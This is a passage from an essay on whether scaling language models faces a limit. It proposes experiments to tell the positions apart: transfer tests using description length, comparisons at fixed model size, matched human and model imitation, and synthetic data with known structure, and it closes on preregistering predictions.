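These results support the third premise of the argument for a limit more than the results on research taste do. Learning which people give which answers to one set of questions helped a model very little with another set. Given the same records in the new studies, the newer models GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro explained less of the individual variation than GPT-4.1 did, although the relative sizes of the three models are not public.

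Park and colleagues probably got better results partly because their model saw answers to related questions from the same survey. Ahn and colleagues found a similar contrast in their own data. On ten questions about people's support for policies, the model's predictions of particular responses accounted for 13.4 percentage points of the variation. On 29 other questions, they accounted for 0.4 points, though people's answers to both sets were about equally stable.

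Limited storage can't explain this shortfall, because the model had each person's full records, about 128,000 characters, in its prompt. Noise explains part of it, but people's earlier answers show that much more was predictable. The records lacked some of the information the model needed. For example, a personality test may not indicate how someone feels about cilantro. The regression's results suggest that the rest of the information was in the records and that the model hadn't learned to use it.

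## Tests that would separate the two positions

Supporters and critics of scaling can both expect progress to slow down, so a flattening curve does little to show which side is right. Take two invented formulas for a model's error on some skill at scale x:

A: error = 0.50 × x^(−0.1)

B: error = 0.20 + 0.30 × x^(−0.2)

With enough scale, the error on Curve A would come arbitrarily close to zero, but the error on Curve B would never fall below 0.20.

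| Scale (x) | Error on curve A | Error on curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.397 | 0.389 |
| 100 | 0.315 | 0.319 |
| 1,000 | 0.251 | 0.275 |
| 10,000 | 0.199 | 0.248 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.126 | 0.219 |

Both curves flatten. On curve A, the first tenfold increase in scale removes 0.103 of error and the fourth removes 0.052. From x = 1 to x = 100, the curves differ by less than 0.01, and the curve with the floor is lower until about x = 58. A researcher who stopped at x = 100 could easily pick the wrong curve.

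Separating the two positions by measuring more carefully at small scales takes many test questions. If error means the share of test questions a model gets wrong, it takes about 15,000 questions at x = 10 for the gap between the curves to be twice the typical sampling error, compared with about 300 at x = 10,000. These figures assume the researcher already knows both formulas. In practice she has to estimate the constants from the same data, and other constants might bring the curves even closer together.

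Real scaling data have the same problem. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, fitted the usual formula to four published sets of training runs, then searched for other constants that fitted at least as well. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest amount of compute in the data, equally good fits gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the data set. Part of this difference came from the usual fitting method, which often stops short of the best fit. But on artificial data, the estimates from two fits within 1% of the best possible one still differed by a factor of 75.

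The floor is especially hard to estimate. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained many models with 4 to 34 million parameters and fitted curves to separate samples of 128 runs. The curves agreed near the data, but their floors varied widely. When the researchers compared two model designs, the one that did worse at the tested sizes appeared to overtake the other at larger sizes if each design had its own floor, but never did if they shared one. Lourie and colleagues conclude that nobody should rely on an estimated floor until the curve has begun to level off, and that testing a few widely spaced sizes should be more informative than testing many close together.

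Leaving the floor out of the formula distorts the rest of the curve. Barkeshli and colleagues found that it can cut the estimated exponent by more than half, much as curve A fits the early points of curve B with an exponent of 0.1 instead of 0.2. *Skaling* (2026) describes a way to estimate the curve's shape by fitting the differences in loss between pairs of models, which cancels out the floor. The researcher still has to estimate the floor afterwards from the loss that the curve doesn't explain.

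An experiment that relies on the curve alone therefore has to span several tenfold increases in scale with the same training recipe throughout. It takes less compute to measure something for which the two positions predict different results at feasible scales, and there are at least four ways to do that.

### Whether one case makes the next one cheaper

A transfer test measures how much data a model needs to learn a new instance after training on n others. To test style, a researcher could train copies of one model on the work of 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 columnists. She would then train each copy on a new columnist's work and count how many columns it needed to imitate that writer to a set standard.

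If the third premise of the argument for a limit is right, modeling the thousandth columnist will take as many resources as modeling the first. If columnists share structure, each new one will take fewer resources as more are added, until the amount levels off at what is needed to capture that columnist's peculiarities. People who think style is compressible expect this decline. Those who rely only on a model's ability to store residuals can accept either result, although without a decline their version of scaling would require enormous resources.

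Prequential coding measures how many bits it takes to encode the columns with a model that learns from them in sequence. The model predicts the first column, and the researcher adds up the log₂(1/P) bits needed to encode each token, where P is the probability the model gave that token. The model then trains on that column, predicts the second, and so on. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) applied this method to the labels of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The 60,000 training labels take about 199,000 bits to encode without a model, and they took 4,100 with a network that learned as it went along.

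Part of that total is the cost of learning, and part is for things the model never learns to predict. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, separate the two by subtracting what the finished model would need for the same number of new examples:

excess = total bits − number of examples × final loss per example

Suppose 50 columns take 200,000 bits in total, and the finished model needs 3,000 bits for each new column. The excess is 50,000 bits. If a copy already trained on a thousand other columnists also ends at 3,000 bits per column but has an excess of only 20,000, the earlier training has reduced the bits spent on learning this columnist by 30,000.

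It matters that both copies finish at the same level, because a low excess can mean either that the model already knew the columnist's habits or that it failed to learn them. Donoway and colleagues show that the expected excess is zero when the labels are random, since nothing the model learns helps with new examples.

The excess probably also overstates the residual r, because a slow learner uses more bits than the habits contain. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that a similar quantity is an upper bound on the description length of a trained network's parameters.

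The main confound is that a model may be learning the format of the task. A copy trained on ten columnists might learn the eleventh faster only because it has learned how long a column is, or has stopped writing like a chatbot. The researcher could train a control copy on the same columns with the bylines shuffled. The control would learn what columns are like in general, but not what one columnist's pieces have in common. If the main copy then learned the eleventh columnist faster than the control did, the difference would come from having learned how columnists differ.

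A flat result from a small test would be weak evidence of a limit. Donoway and colleagues describe tasks in which a model has to be trained on every concept in a set before it can generalize. With 100 equally common concepts, that takes about 520 random examples on average, and most of the benefit may come near the end. Ten columnists might be too few to reveal what columnists have in common. Gains on rare cases can also be hard to see in an average, since a rule that saves one bit on 1% of examples lowers the average by only 0.01 bits.

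The results already described include evidence for both positions. Models that learned research taste in computer science applied it to physics, whereas fine-tuned digital twins predicted people's particular responses less well than untuned ones.

### Holding the size of the model fixed

Li compared newer and older models with the same number of parameters and found that scores on reasoning rose quickly while scores on rare facts barely changed. A second test would make the same comparison for a skill such as writing captions or imitating an author. If the skill is mostly shared structure, better training should keep improving it. If it is mostly residual, newer models should do no better than older ones unless they are larger.

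A flat trend wouldn't by itself show that scaling fails, because a larger model might store the residuals. The researcher also needs to compare models of different sizes that came out at about the same time. The combinations would suggest different explanations:

| Newer models of the same size | Larger models of the same age | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Improve | Improve | Training is finding more shared structure, and extra size also helps |
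| Stay flat | Improve | The skill is mostly residual, and storage is the constraint |
| Improve | Stay flat | The training recipe was the constraint |
| Stay flat | Stay flat | The data lack the information, the test is poor, or there is a floor |

The test would need a lot of readers. If they chose between a human caption and a model's caption 2,000 times for each model, the typical sampling error would be about one percentage point. Over two years, a gain as fast as the one on MMLU would be 14 points, which would be obvious, but a gain as slow as the one on Li's facts would be about 2 points, which would be hard to distinguish from no gain.

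The main confound here is that models differ in training as well as size. Developers may train newer models for whatever test is popular, which would make a skill look more compressible than it is. Post-training might also make prose blander while the underlying model improves, and the two effects could cancel out. To reduce both problems, the researcher could take the version of each model from before post-training and give them all the same further training on the same texts.

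Controlled memorization studies, such as Allen-Zhu and Li's with invented biographies, avoid the problem by training every model from scratch on the same data. A similar experiment could invent authors, give each a set of habits, and test whether some model designs learn the habits of more authors than other designs of the same size.

### The same record for a model and a person

When a model imitates someone badly, the record it learned from may not contain enough information for anyone to do better. A full-information test checks this by giving the same record to the model and to skilled humans. For example, each might read everything a columnist has published and then write a new column in her style on an assigned subject. Her regular readers or her editor would judge the columns without knowing who wrote each one.

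If humans can use something in the record that scaling can't capture, they should keep their lead as models grow. If scaling is enough, the lead should shrink and eventually disappear. If humans and models both do badly, the record probably lacks the necessary information or the columnist is unpredictable, and neither would show a limit specific to machines.

The per-author fine-tuning experiment came close to this, but its models saw far more of each author's work than the human writers did. Giving the writers equal exposure would take a long time, since a million tokens is about 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. Experiments with digital twins could add a quicker version by giving perceptive people the interview transcripts and asking them to guess each interviewee's answers. Their scores would show how much of the information in a transcript a good reader can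 use.

Prior knowledge is the hardest thing to equalize between the model and the human mimic. The model's training data may include a hundred reviews of the columnist's work, while the mimic has spent decades among people and knows what it is like to be embarrassed. In terms of conditional complexity, K(x|y), the two have different prior knowledge y even when x is the same. Choosing an unknown writer, or one who began publishing after the model's training data ended, removes the reviews but not the mimic's experience of life. A human win would therefore leave open whether the model lacked an ability or only background data.

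### Data whose structure the researcher already knows

With invented data, a researcher can decide exactly how much the cases have in common. She could write a program that generates 1,000 artificial authors from a shared grammar of a million bits, with another 5,000 random bits for each author's habits. A complete description takes

1,000,000 + 1,000 × 5,000 = 6,000,000 bits

At 2 bits per parameter, a model would need three million parameters to store all six million bits of information. A model with one million parameters could hold the grammar and the habits of about 200 authors.

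Both sides accept that random habits take up space, so the test is whether models learn the grammar. If scaling reliably finds shared structure, larger models should learn the whole grammar and need few examples of each new author. If the training recipe misses structure, as some critics suspect, the models will memorize authors one at a time even though a shorter description exists. The researcher could also vary the amounts of grammar and habit, record a learning curve for each mixture, and compare these curves with those for real columns.

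The random walks that Barkeshli and colleagues used are close to the extreme case with almost no shared structure. They are useful for studying floors because the entropy of the walk can be calculated from the network, without extrapolation. Each point has about 13 links on average, so even a perfect predictor would need about 3.8 bits per step. Barkeshli and colleagues also moved from ordinary text to simpler data, training models on text generated by small language models and finally on text in which each token depended only on the one before. As the text became simpler, the exponent for parameters changed steadily, while the exponent for data stayed at about 0.5. So the parameter exponent, at least, may partly reflect how complex a source is.

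However, the model may be unable to find a rule that the researcher knows, because structured data can look random to a learner with too little computing power, as Finzi and colleagues stress. An artificial grammar might also be much easier or much harder to find than whatever good columnists have in common.

In *The KoLMogorov Test*, Yoran, Zheng and colleagues (2025) gave models sequences of numbers and asked for the shortest program that would print each one. The natural sequences came from Wikipedia text, human DNA and recorded speech. The artificial ones came from random programs that combined simple operations, such as counting upwards, reversing a list or interleaving two lists. Yoran and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a million of these artificial sequences and their programs. The table shows how often each model's program printed the right sequence.

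| Model | Text | DNA | Artificial sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 1.4% | 3.7% | 8.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 9.6% | 22.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 6.5% | 24.8% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o | 54.2% | 50.3% | 44.7% |
| 8-billion-parameter model trained on artificial sequences | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.5% |

Correct programs weren't necessarily short. When Yoran and colleagues inspected a sample of programs from the largest Llama model and GPT-4o, more than 95% of the correct ones for natural data just spelled out the sequence in some form. On average, correct programs from all the models without special training were longer than gzip's output. The specially trained model's programs were 56% as long as gzip's output on the artificial sequences, but what it had learned was useless for text and DNA.

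The test covers models from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better. It is also a poor measure of anything like wit. Each natural sequence was 128 bytes, or about 20 words of text, and the program had to print it without using anything the language model had learned, such as its knowledge of English. A low score on text therefore doesn't show that the model lacks useful structure.

In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, Ozelim and Zenil (2026) built a related test with an exact standard of comparison. They listed all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions for a very simple computer and gave shorter programs more weight. After seeing a few examples of a hidden program's behaviour, they could discard every program that didn't fit the examples and add up the weights of the rest to get the best possible prediction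 for anyone who starts from those weights.

Ozelim and Zenil tested 105 model set-ups, including open models with 0.8 billion to 675 billion parameters. The best answered 92% of questions correctly. Accuracy rose with scale, but the models' probabilities didn't get closer to the ideal ones. Of the 46 set-ups whose probabilities were available, 45 were further from the ideal than a program that picked each symbol at random. But Ozelim and Zenil didn't tell the models which computer they had used or how they had weighted the programs, so the gap may partly reflect different assumptions about which programs are likely. A comparison with human mimics has the same problem with background knowledge.

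### Saying in advance what would count

A test can't settle a dispute if either side can reinterpret the result afterwards. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) distinguish a weak scaling hypothesis from a strong one. The weak hypothesis is that a model's error on new data falls as a power law as training compute grows. The strong one is that new cognitive abilities appear unexpectedly as the error falls. They consider the weak hypothesis testable but uninteresting unless lower error brings new abilities, and the strong one important but not yet testable.

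They say a curve that stopped falling would refute the weak hypothesis, which is true if the hypothesis predicts a pure power law like curve A. But researchers usually fit a formula with a floor, and curve B would still fit that formula after becoming almost flat. The weak hypothesis therefore needs a stated floor, or at least a range for one, before a flattening curve can count against the hypothesis.

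Critics of the strong hypothesis object that it rarely says which abilities will appear or when, so almost any new ability can confirm it and the absence of a particular one can't refute it. Falling loss doesn't provide those predictions either. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks improved predictably with scale.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin add that sudden jumps may come from the way a test is scored. Suppose a model has to give a ten-digit answer and is scored only on whether the whole answer is right. Steady progress on each digit then looks like a sudden gain in arithmetic ability. If the model gets each digit right 70% of the time, it will get the whole answer right about 3% of the time. At 90% per digit the figure is 35%, and at 99% it is 90%.

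Strict scoring can also hide improvement in a skill. If a good joke required ten independent choices to all be right, a model that improved from 50% to 70% accuracy on each choice would go from 0.1% good jokes to 3%. Someone who counted only good jokes might report that scaling had done almost nothing for humour.

People who predict a limit should also specify what would count against their prediction. "Wit" and "taste" are no more exact than "new abilities", and a critic can always say that what a model has learned isn't real taste. Zador's 2019 doubts about matching a four-year-old's language and reasoning were specific enough for later models to count against them. Mastroianni's prediction is harder to check, because if a model ever wrote better posts than his, he would credit a new method and not scaling. Unless he says beforehand which methods count as scaling, no model could prove him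 wrong. Similarly, no failure at a finite scale can refute the claim that enough scale will eventually capture everything.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend preregistration, in which researchers publish their predictions, methods and planned analysis before they see any results. They also warn that a test designed for people may not measure the same thing in a model. A high score for puns might be weak evidence of how well a model handles other jokes, so researchers making a prediction about wit should name several tests on which scores ought to improve together.

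A supporter and a critic of scaling might, for example, agree to train models of 1 billion, 10 billion, 100 billion and 1 trillion parameters with the same recipe. For each model, regular readers of a columnist would make 2,000 choices between her real columns and the model's imitations, which gives a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. The supporter might predict that the share of choices that correctly pick the real column will fall by at least 5 points with each tenfold increase in size, while the critic might predict that it will stay above 75% for all four models.

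The critic would also have to say what kind of limit she has in mind. No finite experiment can establish a hard limit, but she could register a practical one by predicting that a specific budget won't be enough. For a recipe limit, she could predict that changing how the 10-billion-parameter model is trained will improve its imitations more than making it a hundred times larger.
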